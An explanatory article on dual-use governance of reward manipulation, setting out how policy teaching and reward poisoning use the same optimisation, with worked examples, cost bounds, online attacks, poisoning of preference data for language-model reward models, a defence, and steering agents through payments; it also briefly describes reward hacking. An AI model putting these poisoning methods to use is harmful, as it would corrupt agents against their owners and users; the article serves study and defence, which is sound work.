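# Governing dual-use research on steering AI agents through reward manipulation

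## What reward manipulation is and what dual-use oversight means

Reward manipulation is deliberately changing the rewards of an artificial intelligence (AI) agent in order to change how it behaves. The agents concerned are programs that receive a numerical score after they act and, over many rounds, shift towards the actions that bring higher scores. Whoever sets the scores can therefore influence the agent's behaviour. An intruder can teach a company's agent bad habits with much the same methods that the company can use to teach it good ones, and researchers publish those methods openly.

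Biologists use the term "dual-use research" for research that can be used for both good and harm. Governments, funders and journals have introduced controls on the riskiest of this research, and some people now propose extending those controls to AI.

### How an agent learns from rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that deals with learning from scores. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) use "agent" for the learner and "environment" for everything it interacts with. Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* reduces every such problem to three signals. The environment presents a state, which is the information the agent can use to choose an action. The agent then takes an action. One step later, the environment returns a reward, which is always a single number, along with the next state, and the cycle repeats.

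Parcel collection is an everyday example. In *Integrated Order Dispatching and Routing for Last-Mile Pickup via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to plan the rounds of couriers who pick up parcels from customers. The state includes the courier's position and usual speed, the remaining orders and their time windows, the hour, the traffic and the weather. The action is the choice of the next order. Travel time and arriving outside the time window both lower the score for that choice. They tested the system on records from Cainiao Logistics, a delivery company, and in a simulation of live operation. *Coordinated Multi-Drone Last-mile Delivery* (2025) uses a similar setup for drones, where the state includes the battery level and the action is the choice of an area to serve.

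The reward function is the rule that gives the agent a score for each action in each situation. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and it may name one action or give each action a probability. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as outside the agent, even when it happens inside a robot's body, because the reward defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will.

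An agent that grabbed the best immediate reward every time would plan poor rounds. What it tries to maximise is the expected return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward for the action at step $t$, and the discount rate $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and later rewards count more as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

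Suppose a courier at the depot has two orders. Customer A is 5 minutes away and will be in all day. Customer B is 12 minutes away and leaves in 13 minutes. The two addresses are 10 minutes apart. The courier loses one point per minute of travel and another 20 for a late pickup. Going to A first gives rewards of −5 and then −30, because the courier reaches B too late. Going to B first gives −12 and then −10. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ compares only −5 with −12, so it goes to A first. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the totals are −32 for A first and −21 for B first, so the agent goes to B first and makes both pickups on time.

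Training takes the agent from a bad policy to a good one. An agent that has the full reward function and knows how the environment will respond can compute the best policy. Usually it has neither and must learn by trial and error. In the system of Xu and colleagues, a neural network draws up a trial round for a random set of orders, and a slower-changing copy of the network draws up its own round for the same orders, always taking the option it rates highest. Training makes the choices in the trial round more likely next time if that round costs less than the copy's, and less likely if it costs more. At this stage the network learns only from the costs, so changing them will make the same procedure produce a courier with a different policy.

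### One lever, two uses

In the two-customer example, someone could add a bonus of 12 points for visiting A first. That round would then score −20 and the other −21, so the far-sighted agent would drive to A first and arrive late at B. Any bonus above 11 points would have the same effect. "Visit A first" is the target policy here, meaning the policy that the person changing the rewards wants the agent to adopt.

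If that person is the firm's own dispatcher, who knows that A's parcel holds a blood sample, the bonus is policy teaching, which is reward manipulation by someone entitled to shape the agent. If it is a rival who wants customer B to take her business elsewhere, the same bonus of 12 is reward poisoning, which is reward manipulation by an attacker against the interest of the agent's owner or users. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* that poisoning is mathematically equivalent to machine teaching with an adversary as the teacher.

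The mathematics of reward manipulation does not require the party changing the rewards to be entitled to shape the agent's behavior, and the early papers did not require it either. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, describe an "interested party" who can add limited incentives to an agent's environment but cannot punish the agent or impose actions on it. Their examples include a teacher who hands out gold stars and a firm that discounts its goods to persuade a consumer to buy, though the firm's entitlement to influence the consumer is much less obvious. The interested party seeks the policy that is worth most to it among those it can teach. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, consider a party that has already chosen the policy it wants, as an attacker usually has.

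*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models a hostile use of reward manipulation. The attacker observes each state, action and reward, and passes an altered reward to the learner. The sum of all the alterations must stay within a budget. The size of this budget matters because some environments resist low-budget attacks even when the learner has no special defences.

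Reward manipulation can be confused with reward shaping and reward hacking. Reward shaping, in the strict sense that Rakhsha and colleagues describe, alters rewards only to speed up learning and leaves the best policy unchanged. Reward hacking happens when an agent collects reward in a way its designer never intended. Sutton and Barto give the standard warning that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may take them even when doing so loses the game. In that case, the designer specified the wrong reward, and nobody tampered with it.

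### Three places to change a reward

The most direct place to manipulate rewards is the environment in which the agent trains. Rakhsha and colleagues study an attacker who either rewrites the reward function before the agent plans or alters the feedback step by step while the agent learns. The attacker knows the original environment but does not need to know the agent's algorithm or internal parameters. In practice, the attacker needs access to the channel that carries the rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues mention training on an untrusted simulator. For the courier agent, an attacker could edit the lateness penalty in a simulator or falsify arrival records.

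Paying a deployed agent adds to its reward without changing its own reward function. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models a principal, the economist's word for a party who wants something done, facing agents that keep learning as they act. In each round, the principal attaches a payment to each action an agent might take, and the agent's total reward is its own utility plus the payment. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), the participants in a game can instead equip their agents to pay one another.

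A payment can steer an agent only if the agent's choices depend on payments. The agents in these models respond to payments by assumption, but whether agents built on language models do so is an open question. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues that it is plausible and useful to treat AI agents as maximising the money they receive minus the cost of the work, though it concedes that this assumption partly conflates agents with the companies that provide them.

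Recent experiments give that view little support. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, ran 240 trials with two language models on 60 checkable tasks and found that incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). By contrast, a policy for allocating computing resources to the agents raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) tested whether language-model agents doing audit work would give way when their estimates were challenged. They did so in 52 of 1,484 trials when the challenge included a hint of career advancement, compared with 194 of 1,484 when a neutral sentence replaced the hint. The inducement therefore backfired, and the significant drop came in challenges from the audit partner, the agents' superior. The client's chief financial officer seldom moved them,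 with or without an inducement. However, both experiments tested promises in text, not agents that keep learning from payments they have received. Su also measured how well the agents did a task, not whether someone offering payment could turn them towards a different one.

The last place where someone can manipulate rewards is the data used to train a reward model. A language model answering questions has no ready measure of success like minutes on the road, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to score its answers. They show people pairs of answers and record which one each person prefers. The reward model learns from these records, called preference data, to give preferred answers higher scores, which developers use as rewards in training the language model. Someone who can add false comparisons to the data, such as a hired rater or a user whose feedback goes into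 the next round of training, can therefore shift the rewards without directly changing either model. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note that many modern reward signals come from human feedback or interaction data, which people may manipulate strategically.

Attackers can tamper with more than rewards. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), lists attacks that change an agent's action before it takes effect and attacks that change how the environment responds. Rakhsha and colleagues combine changes to the environment's responses with changes to rewards, and note that the environment's responses are the more natural target in some applications, such as managing warehouse stock.

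### What counts as dual use

Dual-use research is research whose results people can use for both good and harm. *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, says that almost all life sciences research could qualify. Government advisers therefore defined a smaller class, dual-use research of concern (DURC), as work that one can reasonably expect, on current understanding, to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or military equipment. The word "directly" matters because US policy singles out results that could do serious harm with little or no modification, rather than results that are only a distant step towards it.

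Research on reward manipulation is almost by definition dual-use in the wide sense. Whether any of it belongs in a class of concern is harder to decide. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) warns that many researchers may not recognise when their work has dual-use potential.

Biologists also distinguish biosafety from biosecurity. As the National Academies use the terms, biosafety concerns laboratory accidents, and biosecurity concerns keeping information and materials from people who would misuse them. WHO's *Piloting of the global guidance framework* also counts inadvertent harm as a risk of dual-use research. The distinction affects the choice of controls, since withholding a paper does not prevent a laboratory leak.

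### Where oversight can act

Oversight can apply to a project's funding, its conduct, the publication of its results, and access to the code, data or models it produces.

Funders can oversee research through pre-funding review, which assesses a project's risks before it receives money. United States agencies have used it for work on dangerous pathogens. A funder can refuse the grant or attach conditions, but it has to judge the risks of results that do not exist yet.

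Once the work is under way, a laboratory or its institution can set rules for how researchers carry it out, and can halt it if something unexpected turns up. For pathogens, these rules concern containment. For reward manipulation, a similar rule might require researchers to test attacks on a simulator or a private copy of a model rather than on a service with real customers.

Publication review is the decision about whether and in what form to publish risky results. It is separate from scientific peer review, in which reviewers check whether a result is correct, because a result may be risky precisely when it is correct. In coordinated disclosure, researchers tell the party who can fix a weakness before they tell the public. This assumes that such a party exists, which is clear for a flaw in one company's product but much less clear for a general method that works on a whole class of learning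 agents.

Access is a separate decision because a paper can describe an attack without including the program that carries it out. Under staged release, the owner widens access to a model or result in steps and can stop if the early steps go badly.

The right time to intervene is disputed. The National Academies quote an earlier expert committee, which observed that much of a manuscript's content may already have spread through colleagues and conference talks by the time it reaches a journal. The committee therefore wanted review to begin at the earliest stages of research. It also saw a use for a check at publication, because publication spreads a result more widely than anything else does, including to people who would misuse it.

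Which of these controls, if any, does research on reward manipulation warrant, and on what evidence? The answer may differ from one control to another, and between a theorem about simulated agents and a working attack on a product that millions of people use. Some of the relevant evidence is technical: how much a published method adds to what an attacker could already do, how much harm could follow, and how much defenders would lose without the method. The rest is evidence of whether the controls have worked where people have tried them.

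## Policy teaching and reward poisoning: the same calculation for a teacher and an attacker

The earliest work in this line was about parents and teachers, not attackers. Zhang and Parkes tested their 2008 method on a simulated child who walks home from school across a small grid and would rather stay in the park. The parents can add extra rewards, but not penalties, to squares of the grid, and the child then plans his best route given those rewards. The researchers gave the parents a budget large enough to teach the child to visit the park and then come home, but rarely large enough to teach him to skip the park.

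How hard it is to compute the rewards depends on what the parents ask for. If they name one exact policy, a computer can find the incentives quickly by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Zhang and colleagues presented that version in 2009. If the parents ask for whichever teachable policy is worth most to them, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case without the running time exploding as the grid grows. Zhang and Parkes proved this by recasting the classic knapsack problem as a teaching problem. The agent will carry an item only if it is paid for the weight, so choosing the best items to pay for within a budget is the same task as choosing the best load within a weight limit. Their solver took about 20 seconds with 16 squares and four to seven minutes with 20.

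The parents may also not know what the child likes. In that case they guess his rewards from his present route, offer incentives that ought to work if the guess is right, and watch what he does. They then discard every guess that his response contradicts. The best variant of this method needed fewer than seven rounds on average. Zhang and Parkes preferred it to asking questions, partly because someone who cannot impose actions can hardly compel answers. An outsider probing somebody else's agent would be in the same position. The child in the model is unusually easy to probe, though, because he never holds out for a bigger incentive. Zhang and Parkes left agents who might do so to later work.

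In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019) study an attack on a learner that uses a file of past experience. Each record gives a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and the attacker edits the rewards before learning starts. In a passage on related research, they write that "teaching and attacking are mathematically equivalent". *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, by Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), is the conference version of the longer paper that draws the same equivalence with machine teaching. Its list of existing work on poisoning attacks begins with the policy-teaching papers of 2008 and 2009, and so classifies rewards such as gold stars and extra television time as attacks.

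### The calculation

In the form that Rakhsha and colleagues use, the problem is to find the smallest change to the rewards that makes the target policy beat every other policy by a margin:

$$\min_{R}\ \lVert R-\overline{R}\rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi_\dagger,R)\ \ge\ \rho(\pi,R)+\epsilon \ \text{ for every policy } \pi\neq\pi_\dagger$$

Here $\overline{R}$ is the original reward function, $R$ is the altered one, $\pi_\dagger$ is the target policy, and $\pi$ is any competing policy. The score $\rho(\pi,R)$ is the long-run average reward per step that a policy earns under a given reward function or, for agents that discount future rewards, the discounted total multiplied by a constant. Without the margin $\epsilon$ (epsilon), the target might tie with another policy, and the agent could pick either.

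The double bars denote the size of the change, and $p$ selects the norm used to measure it. At $p=1$ the norm adds up the sizes of the individual changes. At $p=2$ it is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squares. At $p=\infty$ only the largest single change counts. The choice depends on what the person wants to limit. Someone who hopes that no individual reward will look odd would use $p=\infty$. Ma and colleagues point out that $p=1$ lets an attacker alter only a small fraction of the records, which can be easier to carry out and harder to detect.

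In a small example, an agent chooses between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 0 now and 2 one step later. Action B gives a reward of 1 now and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, A is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and B is worth 1, so the agent picks A. Suppose someone wants to change the rewards so that B is worth 0.1 more than A. A is currently worth 0.8 more, so the changes must shift the difference by 0.9 in B's favour.

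Raising B's reward by 0.9 is enough, since B is then worth 1.9 and A is worth 1.8. Cutting A's later reward by 1.0 also works, because discounting reduces the effect of that cut to 0.9. The person can also raise B's reward and lower both of A's rewards by the same amount $x$. That changes the difference in value between B and A by $x + x + 0.9x = 2.9x$, so $x$ must be 0.9/2.9, or about 0.31.

| Change | Sum of changes ($p=1$) | Euclidean distance ($p=2$) | Largest change ($p=\infty$) |
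|---|---|---|---|
| Raise B's reward by 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cut A's later reward by 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Change all three by about 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.31 |

The first row has the smallest possible sum, and the third has the smallest possible maximum change. The best solution by Euclidean distance is very close to the third row. It raises B's reward by 0.32 and lowers A's rewards by 0.32 now and 0.29 later.

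As with the courier's bonus, the calculation is the same whoever does it, because it has no input for who owns the agent or who bears the loss. An owner and a competitor who both want B would each enter the rewards 1, 0 and 2, the discount rate 0.9, the target B and the margin 0.1. If they also chose the same norm, the same altered rewards would work for both.

The ban on negative incentives in Zhang and Parkes leaves only the first row of the table, so a parent with 0.9 to spend can teach B but a parent with 0.5 cannot. The ban reflects what the parents are able to change and does not distinguish teachers from attackers. The same limit applies to a briber who can only add payments, but not to an owner who edits her own agent's rewards.

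### When a solution exists and what it costs

For an agent that keeps a separate reward for every action in every state, a solution always exists if the person may change the rewards freely. Ma and colleagues prove this by constructing one. They assign a value of $\epsilon$ to the target action in each state and 0 to every other action, then work backwards to the rewards that produce those values, which are $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ for target actions and $-\gamma\epsilon$ for the rest. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a margin of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the rewards are 0.01 for each target action and −0.09 for any other action.

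The recipe works for any target policy, but it erases the original task. Someone who wants to preserve as much of the task as possible can use standard software to find the smallest change that works. This is possible because the problem of changing only the rewards is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global one.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the software only needs to compare the target policy with its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. With two actions in each of 100 states, the target has 100 neighbours, out of $2^{100}$ policies in total. On a 100-state chain, their program found the optimal reward attack in 0.83 seconds.

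The price depends mainly on how bad the target policy was to begin with. Ma and colleagues compute, for each state, how far the target action falls short of the best alternative under the original rewards, and add the margin. The largest such figure is $\Delta$ (delta). In the worked example it is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. If the cost is the largest single change, their bounds are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)\,\Delta\ \le\ \text{cost}\ \le\ \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\gamma)\,\Delta$$

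which gives a range from 0.045 to 0.855. The true minimum of 0.31 lies inside it. The lower bound shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because a far-sighted agent may collect the same altered reward many times over, and each time adds to the total. Anyone who holds the training data can compute $\Delta$ and so estimate the cost before trying the attack. Rakhsha and colleagues derive similar bounds for agents that maximise average reward. For those agents the margin is expensive to secure in states that they seldom visit, since a reward that rarely occurs must change a lot to shift an average.

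Ma and colleagues ran four small experiments. The sizes below are Euclidean distances, and the last column gives the size of the original rewards, measured the same way.

| Environment | Original best policy | Target policy | Size of the change | Size of the original rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | Stay put | Keep moving | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Grid with costly squares | One route to the goal | Another route to the same goal | 2.64 | 21.61 |
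| Grid with two goals | Go to the nearer goal | Go to the farther, richer goal | 0.38 | 11.09 |
| Simulated vehicle, 400 records | Drive to the origin | Stop one unit away from it | 0.73 | 112.94 |

A change of well under 1% redirected the vehicle, but the attacker's target was modest. It left the vehicle's way of steering almost untouched and moved its destination by one unit. In the two-state case, the target reversed the best policy in both states and had to win by a wide margin, which took a change larger than the original rewards. A low percentage in these experiments therefore does not mean that an attacker could impose any behaviour with so small a change.

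The vehicle example also shows that a solution does not always exist. The vehicle's controller computes the force to apply from a fixed kind of linear formula, so no set of rewards can teach it a policy of a different form. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a target policy that the controller could have learned from some other set of rewards. Attacks that change only how the environment responds, and not the rewards, can also fail. On a four-state chain, Rakhsha and colleagues found no such attack for margins above 0.85, whereas attacks on rewards always succeeded when the changes were large enough.

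### Agents that plan and agents that learn

So far the agent has planned from rewards that someone altered in advance, which Rakhsha and colleagues call the offline setting. In their online setting, the attacker falsifies rewards while the agent learns. Each falsification counts toward a total that the attacker tries to keep low, and this changes the best strategy.

Suppose that over 1,000 episodes the agent in the worked example tries A 20 times while it is learning and chooses B the other 980 times. An attacker who raises B's reward by 0.9 falsifies 980 rewards, for a total change of 882. An attacker who instead lowers A's immediate reward by 0.9 falsifies only 20, for a total change of 18, and has no more rewards to falsify once the agent has settled on B. The online attack of Rakhsha and colleagues likewise leaves the rewards for target actions alone and lowers the others just enough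 to make the agent prefer the target actions.

Their guarantee depends on the agent's regret, which is the reward it loses while learning compared with following the best policy. For a good learning algorithm, regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. In the falsified environment the best policy is the attacker's target, so an agent with low regret seldom departs from it. Both the share of steps on which the agent departs from the target and the average amount by which the attacker changes the reward per step then fall towards zero. An agent that learns well is therefore easier to steer, because the attacker has to change its rewards less.

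In the longer version of the paper, Rakhsha and colleagues tested this on the four-state chain and a nine-state navigation task, averaging 20 runs of each. In the chain, the agent moves left or right along a row of states, and the target policy is always to go right. A move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise lands the agent in a random state. Against UCRL, a learning algorithm that explores less as it learns more, departures from the target policy and the average change to the rewards both kept falling. Against Q-learning, another standard algorithm, both levelled off because the agent kept trying random actions at a constant rate. When attacks also altered the rewards for target actions, the total change grew in proportion to time. The longer version also adds attacks that change both the rewards and the environment's responses. These could require much smaller changes, but with 100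 states they took 273 seconds to compute, compared with 0.61 seconds for attacks on rewards alone.

A teacher who can only add payments cannot use the cheap online strategy and has to pay every time the agent does what she wants. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) models this expense. In each state, a principal offers the agent non-negative payments for particular actions and bears their full cost. The paper's example is an insurer that offers discounts to steer a client towards certain contracts.

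### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Reward shaping in the strict sense cannot redirect an agent, because it only makes changes that leave the best policy the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can make such a change by assigning any number $\phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state $s$ and adding $\gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)$ to the reward for every step from $s$ to a next state $s'$.

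In the worked example, the designer gives the state that follows A a potential of 2 and every other state a potential of 0. A's first reward rises by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and its later reward falls by 2, to 0. The agent now sees the whole value of A at once, which makes learning faster. But A is still worth 1.8 and B is still worth 1, because when the agent leaves a state, the designer takes back what she added when it entered. When Ma and colleagues did the same in their two-state environment, the learner reached its final values after one round of calculation and, as before, stayed where it was.

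A reviewer could therefore confirm from the numbers alone that a change of this form does not make the agent prefer a different policy. For policy teaching in general, the same test would not distinguish a well-meaning teacher from an attacker, because both try to change the policy. Recent work on policy teaching has kept this general form. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a procedure in which a teacher designs new rewards for an agent as it learns. The teacher supplies the environment, a target policy, the agent's learning algorithm, an objective and a set of permitted rewards, all of which an attacker could also supply.

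### Teaching an agent what to avoid

Many owners do not have one exact policy in mind. They want the agent to avoid certain actions in certain states and otherwise to do its job well. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, study this problem and describe it as a dual of reward poisoning. Policies that avoid the forbidden actions are admissible. The designer looks for rewards under which every policy that the agent might reasonably choose is admissible, and tries to keep down the quantity

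$$\lVert \overline{R}-R\rVert_2\ -\ \lambda\,\rho(\pi,\overline{R})$$

The first term is the cost of changing the rewards, as before. The second offsets this cost according to how well the agent's policy $\pi$ performs under the original rewards, and $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how much that performance counts. Since several policies may be close to the best, the designer assumes the agent will choose the one that is worst for her.

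This problem is NP-hard, even when $\lambda$ is 0 and the designer cares only about cost. Unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false, no fast algorithm can guarantee a cost within a factor of roughly the square root of the number of state–action pairs, which is about 20 for an environment with 400 pairs. The problem is hard because the designer has to find a policy to induce at low cost, and the admissible set may contain exponentially many policies.

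The difficulty of the calculation depends on the form of the goal, regardless of whether a teacher or an attacker sets it. Rewards that force one exact policy on an agent can be computed quickly, but finding the optimal way to keep an agent from certain actions is intractable. An attacker who wants only to stop a trading program from ever buying one firm's shares therefore faces the hard problem, while a teacher with an exact policy in mind faces the easy one. Zhang and Parkes found much the same contrast in 2008, in work that involved no attacker.

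NP-hardness is also a worst-case result. Banihashem and colleagues solve the problem exactly for environments in which the agent's actions do not affect what happens next. The designer can then treat each state separately, lowering any rival action's reward that exceeds a certain threshold to that threshold and setting the reward of the best admissible action just above it. For other environments, they offer a search method that improves a solution step by step but is not guaranteed to find the best one. The hardness result is therefore not a reliable barrier to an attacker who will accept a workable solution.

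### A defence built from the attack

An agent that knows how attackers calculate can reason backwards from the rewards it receives. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, start by writing the published attack as a function $\mathcal{A}$. It takes the true rewards, a target policy and a margin, and returns the nearest rewards, by Euclidean distance, under which the target wins by that margin. The agent sees only the altered rewards $\widehat{R}$, and chooses its policy by solving

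$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R}\ \rho(\pi,R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \widehat{R}=\mathcal{A}(R,\pi_\dagger,\epsilon)$$

The agent considers every set of true rewards that the attack would have turned into the rewards it now sees, and picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across those sets. The defence uses the attack formulation as its constraint.

The worked example shows how this helps. An attacker who minimises Euclidean distance leaves B with a reward of 1.32, and A with −0.32 now and 1.71 later, so A appears to be worth 1.22. An undefended agent picks B and actually earns 1. A defended agent notices that B wins by exactly 0.1. This is the gap such an attack would leave, because an attacker who wants to change as little as possible stops as soon as the target reaches the margin. The agent can also work out the direction in which the attacker moved the rewards, though not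 how far. If it now chooses A about 36% of the time and B otherwise, it can expect to earn about 1.28 however far the attacker went. That is better than 1, but well short of the 1.8 it would have earned without an attack.

In this setting, the defence guarantees that the agent's true score will be at least as high as the score it calculates from the altered rewards, but only if the attacker followed the formulation. If he had instead raised B's reward by 0.9, B would again appear to win by exactly 0.1, and the defended agent would mix its actions in the same proportions. It would expect to earn at least 1.86 but would actually earn 1.28.

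The agent must also assume an upper limit on the attacker's margin. If the limit is too low, the defence returns the attacker's target policy and gives no protection. If it is too high, the agent may distrust unaltered rewards. An attacker who knows the defence can get past it by choosing a larger margin, though this requires changing the rewards more. Banihashem and colleagues raise this possibility but leave the strategic interaction between attacker and defender to later work.

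In simulations, the defence recovered part of the performance lost to the attack. On the four-state chain, the best policy scored 0.34 under the true rewards and the defence policy scored 0.03. The target policy scored −0.42, assuming the figure's caption swaps two numbers, as the paper's theorem implies. On the nine-state navigation task and a version of Ma and colleagues' grid, the defence clearly beat the target policy whenever the assumed limit was at least as large as the attacker's margin. Adding random noise to the poisoned rewards weakened the defence, because noise blurs the exact margins that the agent looks for.

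This is good evidence that defenders need to know how attacks work, but weaker evidence that researchers must publish them. Singla and Radanovic had co-written the 2020 attack papers, so they would have known much of the formulation even if it had never been published, although they also drew on work by Ma and colleagues. The case for publication is stronger where other groups take up the work. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), which presents a defence for language model training, cites the attacks by Ma, Rakhsha and their colleagues as part of its case that defences are necessary. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is part of a line of research that seeks provable limits on the harm poisoning can do to agents trained on recorded data.

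### What the attacker must know and control

How much these methods help an attacker depends on what he needs to use them. In Ma and colleagues' setting, he must have the whole training file, be able to edit its rewards, and know how the learner estimates its environment. Rakhsha and colleagues drop the last requirement, but their attacker still needs control of the rewards and full knowledge of the original environment, which they describe as a standard assumption in the field.

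These requirements are hard for an attacker to meet. Someone who has a full model of a company's environment and can write to its reward channel has already got through most of the company's defences. He could do a good deal of damage crudely, for example by attaching large rewards to the behaviour he wants. The published calculation shows how to do it with small changes that are harder to notice. The agent's owner already has the access, so the requirements are no obstacle to her.

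Later attacks require less prior knowledge but just as much access. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* lists several, published from 2021 onwards, in which the attacker starts with no knowledge of the environment and learns about it by interacting with it. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give such an attacker a two-stage method. The attacker first alters rewards to make the target policy look best, while estimating what he needs to know about the environment, and then penalises departures from the target. Under certain technical conditions, including a particular type of learner, the total attack cost over $T$ episodes grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$, so the cost per episode falls as training goes on.

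The same paper's finding that some environments cannot be attacked with only a small total change to the rewards is consistent with the proof that a solution always exists, because the two results make different assumptions. Ma and colleagues let the attacker set each reward separately and by any amount. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study environments in which the rewards are a weighted sum of shared features, so lowering the reward for one action may also lower it for the target action. They also limit the size of the altered rewards, and they count the total change as small only if it grows more slowly than the number of episodes. To keep it small, the attacker must be able to leave the target's own rewards unchanged, as in the online attacks of 2020. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues test whether any permitted set of rewards does this and still gives the target a positive margin. If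 none does, the attacker must keep changing rewards for as long as the agent keeps learning.

They tried the test on three standard simulated control tasks, with targets such as making a two-legged robot run backwards. Since the tasks do not fit the theory exactly, they first trained a program to produce simplified versions that do. They collected 100 versions of each task that the test rated vulnerable and 100 that it rated robust, and ran each attack for up to 20,000 episodes. The attacker got the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable versions. The attack failed in 88% to 93% of the robust versions, so the robust rating was wrong in about one case in ten.

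An owner could use the test to check whether her training environment is vulnerable, and an attacker could use it to choose a victim. Neither should rely on it too heavily, because the simplified version of a task comes out differently each time the program is trained. The same task can therefore pass once and fail the next time, and the test comes with no guarantee for the original task.

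## Steering several learning agents with payments

An outsider who cannot rewrite an agent's rewards can still add to them, for example by offering a courier firm money for a particular delivery. To steer a single agent this way, the outsider has to pay every time the agent complies.

With several agents the bill can be close to zero, because each agent's best choice depends on what the others choose.

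### A promise that costs nothing

In the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose two agents face this choice repeatedly. If both choose stag, each earns 4. If only one chooses stag, it earns 0. An agent that chooses hare always earns 3. Both agents choosing stag and both choosing hare are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its choice alone.

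An outsider can tip the agents towards either one with a single promise. The table gives one agent's earnings.

| Agent's choice | Other agent's choice | No promise | 3.1 promised to a lone stag | 1.1 promised for hare against stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hare | Stag | 3 | 3 | 4.1 |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Hare | Hare | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Under the promise of 3.1, stag is the better choice whatever the other agent does. Both agents choose it, and the outsider owes nothing because neither is alone. The promise of 1.1 makes hare the better choice whatever the other agent does, so both choose hare. The outsider again owes nothing, but each agent earns 3 instead of the 4 it could have earned.

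The agents might belong to two delivery firms that would save money by sharing a depot, provided both move in. A city that wants fewer vans on its roads would promise the payment of 3.1, while a landlord who rents out separate depots would promise the payment of 1.1. The landlord's promise makes hare, a separate depot, the better choice for each firm, so both agents are working correctly when they choose it, yet both firms end up poorer than if they had shared. Once the agents have settled on hare, an auditor looking for suspicious payments would find none.

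Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, which first appeared at a conference in 2003, worked out what such promises cost in general. Their outsider cannot change the rules, force a choice or fine anyone, but can see what the agents choose and has a reputation for paying. They write that such a party may act "in service of the community or for its own benefits". The cost of securing a combination of choices $z$ is

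$$k(z)=\sum_i \max_{x_i}\big[U_i(x_i,z_{-i})-U_i(z)\big]$$

where $U_i$ is what agent $i$ earns without payments, and $(x_i,z_{-i})$ means that agent $i$ switches to $x_i$ while the others stay put. The formula adds up what each agent could gain by being the only one to switch. At an equilibrium nobody can gain that way, so the cost is zero, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. Keeping one agent on stag and the other on hare would cost 4 a round, because the agent on stag could gain 3 by switching and the agent on hare could gain 1.

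Promises that cost the outsider nothing can also decide which agent does better. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, two agents choose between a fast service worth 6 and a slow one worth 4, and sharing a service halves its value. The outsider promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both pick the fast service, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both pick the slow one. Agent 1 then takes the fast service, agent 2 takes the slow one, and the outsider pays nothing. Swapping the promises would give agent 2 the fast service, again without any payment.

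### How much money steering takes

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume agents that understand an offer and act on it at once. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, assume only that the agents learn reasonably well over many rounds. An agent's regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R(T)=\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t(a)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t(a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the agent took in round $t$, and $v_t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in that round, including payments, given what the other agents did. Regret compares the agent's total earnings with what the best fixed action in hindsight would have earned. A no-regret learner is an agent whose average regret, $R(T)/T$, shrinks to zero or below as the number of rounds grows. For many standard learning algorithms, total regret grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$.

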